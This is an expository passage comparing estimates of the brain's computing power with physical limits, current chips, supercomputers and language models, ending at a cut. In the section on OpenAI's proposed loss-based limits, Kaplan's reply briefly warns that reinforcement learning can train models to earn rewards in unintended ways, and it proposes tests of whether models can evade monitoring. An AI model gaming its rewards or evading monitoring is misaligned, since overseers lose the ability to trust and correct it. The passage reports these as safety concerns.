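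Fugaku can perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the simulation had used all of that for 30 seconds, it would have performed about 10^12 FLOPs per neuron per second of activity. At the same rate, simulating 10^11 neurons in real time would take 10^23 FLOP/s. This is an upper estimate, since programs rarely use a machine's full speed. The estimate lies between Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22 for electrical detail and Carlsmith's very rough 10^24 for the layer 5 cell model.

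Detailed simulations of neural tissue would need much less computation if a trained network replaced each neuron model. Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated. Davison and Appukuttan discuss later work that applies the same idea to circuits.

A simulation with the right number of neurons doesn't necessarily do what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have known how they connect since the 1980s. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of what its nervous system does. Carlsmith doesn't think a lack of computing power is the main obstacle. The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds.

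In contrast, Chris Eliasmith's group designed a much smaller model to perform particular tasks, such as recognising numbers and predicting how a sequence of them continues. It uses simple spiking neurons that the computer updates once per millisecond. The model's success suggests that spiking neurons don't need much internal detail to be useful, although these tasks are easy compared with most of what people do.

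### The cost of learning

Most of these substitutes have fixed connections after training, whereas a brain keeps learning. How much computing this learning adds depends on how the brain does it, which nobody knows.

Some proposed models of how the brain learns require little computation. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the two neurons it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, which engineers use to train most artificial networks, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so learning roughly doubles the total. Three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured an estimate of about this size, though neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain could do anything like gradient descent.

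Other proposals require more computing. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi's model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computing as a model with one number per synapse. Methods that also track how the slope of the error changes would take far more, but Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them.

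Training an artificial network takes far more computing than using it once. ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOPs to train, a billion times as many as it needs to classify an image. But a brain can spread its learning over many years. Classifying ten images per second for 20 years would take ResNet-152 about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, and training would add only about a sixth to that.

A person learns far more than 1,000 categories of photograph in that time, and the proportion could be much higher for other skills. Artificial networks also tend to need many more examples than people do. If the brain learns from fewer examples by doing more computing on each one, a count based on recognising images would leave out that extra computing.

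## What today's computers and AI systems show

Engineers know how many operations per second their computers perform, but nobody knows the figure for the brain. The speed of a single AI chip now falls within Merkle's estimated range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, and the largest supercomputers are well above it. However, computer makers count FLOPs, while Merkle's upper figure counts synaptic operations. If Carlsmith is right that replacing one synaptic operation takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, a direct comparison could overstate the machines' power relative to the brain by up to a factor of 100.

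### Chips and supercomputers

A chip calculates faster when its numbers use fewer bits, because it can process far more of them at once. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. AI can often use 8-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 values, or 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16.

Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, contains a little over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* gives its peak speed as 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10^19 with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^19 with 4-bit numbers. Each chip can perform about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 10^16 at 4 bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits are precise enough for a synapse, so the 8-bit figure is the fairest to compare with the brain. It is half of Merkle's upper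 estimate. AMD rates the chip at 1,400 watts, as much power as 70 brains use, not counting the rest of the computer and its cooling.

AI hardware can weigh about as much as a brain. The plug-in card version of Nvidia's H100, an older chip, weighs about 1.2 kilograms and performs up to 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers at 350 watts. Most of the card's mass is metal that carries away heat, and the silicon that does the arithmetic weighs only a gram or two.

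LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500, a ranking that Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) compile twice a year. It performs 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 220 times Merkle's upper figure, and draws 42.2 megawatts, enough to power two million brains. It took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November, when none of the top ten changed position, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

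| Machine | Length of numbers | FLOP/s | Power | FLOP/s for each 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X chip (peak) | 64 bits | 8 × 10^13 | 1,400 watts | 10^12 |
| MI355X chip (peak) | 8 bits | 5 × 10^15 | 1,400 watts | 7 × 10^13 |
| LineShine (measured) | 64 bits | 2.2 × 10^18 | 42.2 megawatts | 10^12 |

If limited to the power a brain uses, the AI chip would still be within Merkle's range with 8-bit numbers, but both machines would fall below it with 64-bit numbers.

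The TOP500 ranks computers by a test that reuses each piece of data many times, which suits fast processors. A second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), makes the processor keep fetching new data from memory. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on this test, 1% of its speed in the main ranking. Japan's Fugaku is a fifth as fast as LineShine in the main ranking but almost three-quarters as fast on HPCG. A brain's work is probably more like the second test, since its signals travel between billions of cells.

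Most new hardware now goes into AI data centres that never enter the Top500 ranking. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the biggest known AI data centres together have the computing power of 15.8 million H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the total is around 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Because 10^15 is also Carlsmith's median estimate for a brain, these sites would have the raw arithmetic speed of some 16 million brains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

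### The operations behind each word

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its parameters are mostly the weights described in the last section, and the model performs about two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses. Comparing the new token with earlier ones takes more computation, which can become substantial in very long texts.

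Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Part of the network is divided into blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026 for anyone to download, has 744 billion parameters. About 40 billion are active for each token, so it performs about 8 × 10^10 FLOPs per token. At 50 tokens per second, several times faster than anyone can talk, this comes to 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than half of Merkle's lowest figure for the brain.

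GLM-5 is not among the strongest models. Its successor GLM-5.3 led the downloadable models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, but closed models had reached the same level six or seven months earlier. The companies that make the leading closed models keep the models' parameter counts secret.

Training budgets give a rough ceiling on the size of some AI models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most versions of its model Claude released that year took fewer than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter for each training token, because it also involves working backwards through the network to correct its weights. Developers normally use at least 20 training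 tokens per parameter, and often hundreds. With N active parameters, training then takes at least 6 × N × 20N FLOPs, so a budget of 10^26 limits N to about 900 billion. Such a model would perform at most 1.8 × 10^12 FLOPs per token, or 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second.

That is still in the lower half of Merkle's range, and models of this kind do expert-level work. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), lists several recent AI achievements: gold-medal results at the university programming world finals, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. The calculation doesn't cover the models behind those results, whose sizes are unknown, but it makes it hard to argue that expert work with text, code or mathematics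 inherently needs 10^17 operations per second or more.

The total computation for a task can also be modest. If a programming job takes GLM-5 a million tokens, it uses 8 × 10^16 FLOPs, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 80 seconds. A million tokens from the largest model that the Claude training budget allows would take such a brain half an hour.

### Memory, training and repeated attempts

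A model that needs few operations per token can still need a large chip, because the hardware has to read every active parameter from memory to write each token. At one byte per parameter, that is 40 billion bytes for GLM-5. An MI355X can read about 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for at most 200 tokens per second. The arithmetic for 200 tokens per second takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 0.3% of what the chip can perform with 8-bit numbers. The whole model needs at least three such chips, because each holds 288 billion bytes, but the percentage stays the same.

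Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each time the chip reads a parameter, it can use it for several tokens. A brain doesn't need to fetch the strength of a synapse, because the synapse itself holds it. It may therefore be easier for a computer to match a brain's operations than to match the flow of data that goes with them.

The count per token also leaves out training. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on about 28.5 trillion tokens, which at six FLOPs per active parameter per token is 7 × 10^24 FLOPs. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 in its first 30 years. Merkle's range, counted as FLOPs, would put that 30-year total between 10^22 and 10^25. So the model has no clear advantage over a person in the number of operations needed to learn a skill, and it may have a large disadvantage. But a developer can run millions of copies of a model after training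 it once, while each person has to learn separately. Evolution has also shaped the brain a person starts with, and nobody has a good way to express that in FLOPs.

Models also sometimes get their best results by trying a problem many times in parallel. GLM-5 would use 8 × 10^18 FLOPs to make a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would take more than two hours to do that much computation. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as it can with a formal proof. For such results, the relevant number is the total computation used by all the attempts, including those that failed.

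In tests by Kelly and colleagues, models' scores depended on how attempts were counted. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and similar questions, the average fell to 85.8%.

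### Uneven ability

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. In one question, the model had to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph had no steam rising from them. In another, it had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on such questions than on text questions, so the main problem is probably not that they perform too few operations while answering.

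Other tests found a similar weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed answers from 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In July, three people averaged 96.1% on *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting faces and separate regions in an image. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite being very good at programming.

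Newer models beat people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests reasoning about how objects would be arranged after an imagined movement. On questions such as which of two things would be closer, people were right 87.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects would be near another, people scored 71.3% and the model 85.6%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the gaps are only approximate. Many human errors came from answering as though nothing had moved.

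This unevenness limits what the operation counts can show about a whole brain. Merkle's figure includes the operations of the tissue that processes sight and sound and controls the body while a mathematician thinks about a proof. A language model that produces the same proof does only part of what the mathematician's brain was doing.

### Getting more ability from each operation

The number of operations needed for a given ability also falls over time, as developers find better methods and better training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They first had to compare old and new models, which is difficult because a test that challenges one generation is often too easy for the next. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted them to the formula

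score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how quickly scores on that test rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit puts all the models on one scale, even models that have no test in common.

Ho and colleagues then related ability to F, the number of FLOPs used in training:

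C = k ln F + b

The constant k describes how much ability increases with extra computing, and b describes the quality of the methods. Models of different sizes trained in the same way share the same b, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, ln F can fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year while C stays the same, so the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

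The uncertainty is large, with a full range from no improvement to a 50-fold annual reduction. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold annual reduction, and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold one. The method also reduces all of a model's abilities to one number and assumes that better methods help small and large models equally. Three other estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are lower, at roughly three- to fourfold a year. A threefold annual reduction would still compound to a factor of 27 after three years, and a sixfold one to 216.

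These figures apply to training. The number of operations per token probably falls more slowly. If developers increase training data in proportion to a model's size, training compute grows with the square of the number of active parameters, so cutting training compute sixfold would reduce the operations per token by a factor of only about 2.4.

McCandlish likewise attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects AI's growing role in research to speed this up. The estimate of 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for GLM-5 therefore reflects the methods of early 2026. A later model may do the same work with less computation, so estimates of this kind don't establish the minimum a task requires.

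### Text prediction as a yardstick

If computing power is a poor measure of ability, we need another way to measure how far AI exceeds people. This need became practical on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had suggested measuring how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

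A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own computer code, which is equivalent to giving the right token a 37% chance each time. GPT-4 scored 0.91. A recent model scored 0.76, equivalent to a 47% chance, and began producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open problems in mathematics.

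Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss stays informative when models outgrow ordinary tests, but he admits that companies use different data, that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go, because some of what comes next in a text is impossible to predict. Near its lowest possible value, a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in ability.

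Jared Kaplan, the physicist whose view of erasing bits came up earlier, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success.

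His figures, which IT之家 reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on the method of Ho and colleagues:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in ability. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Some of the extra ability of o1 and o3 comes from writing out long chains of reasoning, which requires more operations per answer. Kaplan warned that developers could manipulate the measure and that a limit on loss might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train models to earn rewards in unintended ways. He would rather combine tests of finished models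 with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

Microsoft's head of AI doubted that the scores are comparable at all, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss useful but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters, since OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with little change in loss.

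Loss is even less suitable for comparing AI with people. Pachocki's scores compare models only with each other. In a 2022 test by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, people were worse at guessing the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. AI overtook humans by this measure years before it could do most expert work, so a model's being better than people at predicting text doesn't show that it is better at anything else.

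## Comparing the units and calculating the headroom above the brain

Calculating the headroom requires converting between the units of the physical limits (bits transmitted, logical operations and bit erasures) and those of the brain estimates (synaptic operations, additions and FLOPs). No two of these units convert exactly, but rough conversions are good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

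### Exchange rates between the units

The easiest conversion is between bits transmitted and logical operations. In an ordinary circuit, each operation produces a bit that travels along a wire to the next gate, so the two counts are about the same. Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits also agree to within a factor of four.

A logical operation erases between zero bits, for NOT, and about one. An AND gate with random inputs takes in two bits, but its output carries only 0.81 bits of information because it is 0 three times out of four, so the gate discards about 1.2 bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimates that ordinary processors discard up to one bit per gate in each clock cycle. A reversible computer could bring this close to zero, so a limit on erasures limits operations only in machines that erase bits.

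We can convert FLOPs to logical operations by counting the logic gates in a multiplier circuit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using 16 AND gates, eight full adders and four half adders. A full adder adds three bits and takes five gates, while a half adder adds two bits and takes two gates. One multiplication therefore takes 64 logical operations, and the same layout for 8-bit numbers takes 320. This fits well with the 512 erasures per 8-bit multiplication that Carlsmith cites. Working chips also need control circuits, which Ho and colleagues think increase the count roughly tenfold. An 8-bit FLOP therefore takes about 300 to 3,000 logical operations.

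Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each synaptic operation. Multiplying this range by the range for logical operations per FLOP implies that a digital machine needs between 300 and 300,000 logical operations to imitate one spike arriving at one synapse.

These rates describe how much computation it takes to imitate a brain, and they can't be used to work out how many FLOP/s a brain can perform. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a lot of spikes but is only one FLOP. If it takes ten minutes, a brain with 10^14 synaptic operations per second performs 6 × 10^16 of them to complete that FLOP. This is why he avoids giving a single number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. The number depends on whether the machine only has to do the same tasks, has to do them in a brain-like way, or has to be something engineers could realistically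 find by training.

Counting hardware events can also greatly overstate useful work. An H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times per second, so its transistors have about 1.5 × 10^20 chances to switch each second. The chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Counting each chance to switch as a FLOP would therefore overstate its computing power by a factor of 148,000. Merkle's synapse count may overstate the brain's computing power in a similar way, but nobody knows by how much.

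### Headroom for equal mass, energy or power

The table divides each limit by the two ends of Merkle's range, at first treating every unit as equal to one brain operation.

| Limit | Held equal | Highest rate per second | Headroom over 10^16 | Headroom over 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 kilograms | 1.9 × 10^50 bits | 2 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^37 |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | 1.4 kilograms | 1.4 × 10^40 logical operations | 10^24 | 10^27 |
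| Margolus-Levitin theorem | 20 joules | 1.2 × 10^35 logical operations | 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Landauer limit | 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 erasures | 7 × 10^5 | 7 × 10^8 |
| Landauer limit, 512 erasures per operation | 20 watts | 1.3 × 10^19 8-bit FLOPs | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10^6 |
| Silicon chips (Ho and colleagues) | 20 watts | 9 × 10^16 4-bit FLOPs | 9 | 9,000 |

The answers range from 9 to 10^37, mostly because the rows hold different quantities equal. The first row's answer is so large because it counts all the brain's mass as available energy. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter assumes the atoms stay intact, which lowers the answer by ten orders of magnitude, but it still leaves out heat. If each of those 1.4 × 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at body temperature, the machine would give off 4 × 10^19 watts, about 240 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

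The 20 joules in the third row is the energy a brain uses in one second. The Margolus-Levitin theorem concerns the energy a machine contains at any moment, so the choice of one second is arbitrary. A machine that draws 20 watts and holds each joule for only a thousandth of a second contains 0.02 joules, so its headroom is a thousand times smaller. A machine that recycles its energy could hold much more.

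Only the last three rows describe machines that run on the same power as a brain and turn it into heat. Their headroom depends heavily on the conversion rates between units. At 100 FLOPs per synaptic operation and 512 erasures per FLOP, matching Merkle's upper figure would take about 5 × 10^20 erasures per second, and the headroom would fall to a factor of 13. With the tenfold overhead of a working chip, it would almost disappear. This would mean that imitating the brain with logic that erases bits would take a lot of energy, not that the brain itself is close to the Landauer limit.

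*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the gap between the brain and the Landauer limit at about six orders of magnitude. It estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, while the limit at 300 kelvin is 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Six orders of magnitude is a reasonable middle figure if each operation erases one bit. If each erases 512 bits, the gap is two to four orders of magnitude.

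The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the machine. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if researchers state where they draw the system's boundary and which energy uses they include. In the discussion of *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, Cannell estimated that about a thousand graphics processors could run a thousand brain-sized agents on a megawatt. Each agent would use a kilowatt, which is 100 times the power he estimates for the brain but only ten times that of the whole human body. Either comparison is defensible, because a brain needs a body just as a processor needs cooling.

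Some authors use the largest ratio directly. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* starts from 10^50 operations per second per kilogram and supposes that an advanced civilisation can use a billionth of that. It divides this by 10^16 operations per second for a brain and concludes that a computer with the mass of a brain could simulate 1.4 × 10^25 brains in real time. Even a billionth of the limit is ten times what Lloyd thought ordinary matter could do, so this computer would have to turn some of its mass into usable energy. The calculation also treats one logical operation as one brain operation. If each brain operation takes 300,000 logical operations, the number of brains falls to about 5 × 10^19.

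### What silicon chips could reach

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient ordinary silicon chips could ever become. They considered two main sources of heat, one of which is the transistors. They assumed that a transistor uses 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch and that a 4-bit FLOP takes 30 to 3,000 switches. Even the lowest switching energy is about ten times the Landauer limit, because a transistor has to work reliably.

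The other source is the wires between the transistors, which have to be charged whenever a signal changes. The energy this takes for each FLOP is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, so lowering it is the most tempting improvement. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but the current when it is on is then at most about four times the current when it is off. Ho and colleagues thought that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the savings, and used 100 millivolts as their minimum. Current leaking through idle transistors turned out to matter little.

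They then drew random values from these ranges many times, treating each order of magnitude as equally likely. The typical result was a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOPs per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. They estimate that this is about 200 times the H100's energy efficiency.

The headroom may be larger than that. Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit FLOP takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, but real chips don't gain nearly that much. The newer MI355X is only twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. At its peak it performs about 7 × 10^12 4-bit FLOPs per joule, about 1/660 of their estimated maximum.

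At 20 watts, the maximum is 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10^16 with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit maximum is only about twice Merkle's upper estimate for the brain, which is 10^16 synaptic operations per second. If each synaptic operation takes 100 FLOPs, even the best silicon chip would need about 850 watts to match that estimate with 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith's median estimate is lower, at 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives an 8-bit headroom of about 23.

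This ceiling applies to one kind of technology. Ho and colleagues left out reversible logic, analog and optical computing, and designs that, like synapses, store and process data in the same place, any of which could exceed the ceiling.

Computers can use more than 20 watts, and developers can build more chips, but other constraints then apply. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that shortages of power, cooling, networking and data centres may hold AI back well before any fundamental limit does. It uses "physical headroom" to mean the ratio between the computing that the available infrastructure can support and the amount that human-level AI would need. It uses an illustrative value of 100 for this ratio and assumes that physical computing capacity grows by about a quarter each year. These assumptions illustrate how the model behaves, but a factor of 100 is probably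 closer to what matters in the next few years than a factor of 10^34.

### Serial speed

All these figures add up the work of many parts running at once. Systems can also be compared by how many steps they can perform one after another, which matters when each step needs the result of the last.

Merkle estimates that each synapse takes one millisecond, which would let a brain perform about 1,000 sequential steps per second. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which is already 1.8 million times faster. Bledsoe's limit of 10^20 steps per second for a serial machine would leave headroom of a factor of 10^17 above the brain, and Gorelik's limit of 10^43 would leave a factor of 10^40.

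This comparison avoids converting synaptic operations into FLOPs, but a clock cycle isn't the same as a neural step. In one millisecond, a brain can update a huge number of synapses at once. A chip with fewer parallel parts may need many cycles to do the same work. If it needs a thousand cycles, its advantage falls from 1.8 million to 1,800.

Moving data can reduce the advantage much further. Memory speed limits the MI355X to 200 tokens per second with GLM-5, which is tens of times faster than a person talks, rather than a million times. Models can read faster than they write because they can process many tokens of an existing text together. Current models can read several books within seconds, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how AI might develop beyond human level.

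Size also limits serial speed. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of the H100's clock, so a larger machine can't synchronise all its parts on every cycle. A brain-sized machine is just small enough to do this. The distant parts of a warehouse-sized machine have to work independently, and the machine's advantage over a brain comes mostly from parallel work.

### How much does life compute?

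The choice of unit can greatly change an estimate, as a 2025 dispute shows. A standard estimate gives each neuron about 10^3 operations per second, since a spike lasts about a millisecond. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, argued that this estimate leaves out a much faster process found in almost all complex cells.

The process involves tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and forms large networks in the protein fibres of a cell's internal skeleton. When many tryptophan molecules share a single particle of light, they can release it faster than one molecule can alone, an effect called superradiance. Kurian calculated that a bundle of these fibres could perform up to 10^13 operations per second, within a factor of 100 of the Margolus-Levitin limit for the energy of the light.

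He estimated that all complex life contains 465 billion tonnes of carbon, or nearly 5 × 10^26 cells at a billionth of a gram each, and assumed 100 fibres per cell. At 10^13 operations per fibre per second, this gives more than 10^41 operations per second. The older method, which counts only animal neurons, gives about 10^25.

Kurian concluded that life on Earth could have performed at most 10^60 operations in its history, about the square root of the 10^120 that the observable universe could have performed. His inputs multiply to about 7 × 10^58, so the match with the square root depends partly on generous rounding.

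For a brain with 10^11 neurons and one bundle in each axon, Kurian's figure gives 10^24 operations per second, a hundred million times Merkle's upper estimate. Kurian calculated that a brain running this way could give off up to 10^5 watts while correcting its errors. He considered this sustainable because it would use only 0.1% of the energy in the brain's mass over 30 years. But a brain gets its energy from food, which supplies 20 watts, so it could run at full speed for no more than a five-thousandth of the time. His group's experiments detected superradiance in the fibres at room temperature but didn't show that cells use it to process information.

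Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to check Kurian's result and got very different numbers. They counted "bio-ops", meaning any small molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures about 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight, and making or breaking a bond takes roughly 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. Dividing the power by the energy per bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life, and 10^50 to 10^52 over the Earth's history.

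This is eight to ten orders of magnitude below Kurian's maximum. In their reply, Lloyd and Reilly partly misdescribe Kurian's article. They say his maximum assumes that living things compute with all of their mc², and that his lower figure of 10^40 comes from superradiance. In the article, the higher figure comes from superradiance and the lower one from neurons. The two sides still disagree, because they count different events.

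Gorshkov also estimates 10^35 bits per second for all life. *Life's Energy and Information* explains that this estimate assumes living things compute at nearly the greatest possible efficiency, about kT per bit. It agrees with the top of Lloyd and Reilly's range because both estimates divide the energy captured by photosynthesis by a similarly small energy per bit. Neither measures how much information organisms process.

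Lloyd and Reilly also estimate the brain's computing power at a few times 10^12 operations per second from the information in spikes, and at 10^15 to 10^18 from the firing of neurons or synapses. Their highest figure, 10^19 per second, counts molecules of neurotransmitter. It assumes 10^11 neurons firing ten times per second, 10^3 synapses per neuron and 10^4 molecules released at each synapse. The next table gives the headroom at 20 watts if each of these events counts as one operation and each operation in the machine erases one bit.

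| What counts as an operation | Brain's rate per second | Headroom at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information in spikes (Lloyd and Reilly) | about 3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^9 |
| A neuron or synapse firing (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^15 to 10^18 | 7,000 to 7 × 10^6 |
| A neurotransmitter molecule binding (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^19 | 700 |
| A superradiant operation (Kurian) | 10^24 | 0.007 |

Every row uses the same brain, power supply and physical limit, so the headroom varies by more than eleven orders of magnitude only because the definition of an operation changes. A headroom below one means only that a machine running on 20 watts couldn't erase a bit for each of these events.

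By the same method, Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the whole human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, which they say is about as many operations as all the world's computers perform. Most of these bio-ops keep cells alive and can't be used for other computation. Merkle's units are better for comparing brains with computers, because spikes and synapses carry the signals that control what a person does.

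Kurian's group later applied the Margolus-Levitin theorem to a slime mould, a single large cell with no neurons (Bajpai, Lucas-DeMott and colleagues, 2025, *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum*). They photographed more than 500 samples every half hour as the samples grew. They used the area each sample explored and the chemical energy available to it to calculate a maximum of about 10^33 logical operations in 24 hours. That is about 10^28 per second, a trillion times Merkle's upper figure for the human brain.

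Slime moulds can find short routes between pieces of food, but they are not a trillion times more capable than people. The trillionfold figure comes from comparing a theoretical maximum for the mould with a count of events in the brain. Applying the theorem to a brain's 20 joules gives a maximum of 10^35 operations per second, which is higher than the mould's. Neither maximum measures how well the mould or the brain solves problems.

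### Merkle's desktop computer

Merkle predicted in his 1989 article that mature nanotechnology would allow a desktop computer to perform 10^25 gate operations per second. With the right software, he wrote, it would match the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Those numbers are 10^25 divided by 10^16 and by 10^13, so he was treating one gate operation as one brain operation.

Converting the units lowers his estimate considerably. His lower figure for the brain counts additions. An 8-bit addition needs eight full adders, or 40 gate operations, so the machine would equal 25 billion people. His upper figure counts synaptic operations. If each takes one 8-bit multiplication, the machine equals about three million people, and if each takes 100 multiplications, about 30,000. The overhead of a working chip could reduce this to 3,000, which would still be remarkable for a desktop computer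 but is far short of all humanity.

Heat is the other problem. If each gate operation erases one bit at room temperature, the computer gives off a theoretical minimum of 29 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles. With the switching energies that Ho and colleagues consider possible for silicon, the transistors alone would give off between 300 kilowatts and 10 megawatts. Even at the Landauer limit, a more practical desktop machine using 1,500 watts could perform only about 5 × 10^23 bit-erasing operations per second.

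The forecast therefore depends on reversible computing, or on a desk with far more power and cooling than usual. The quantum speed limit allows 10^25 operations per second with about two billionths of a joule, if the machine can keep reusing that energy. It is unknown whether engineers can build reversible machines that compact and fast.

### From operations to ability

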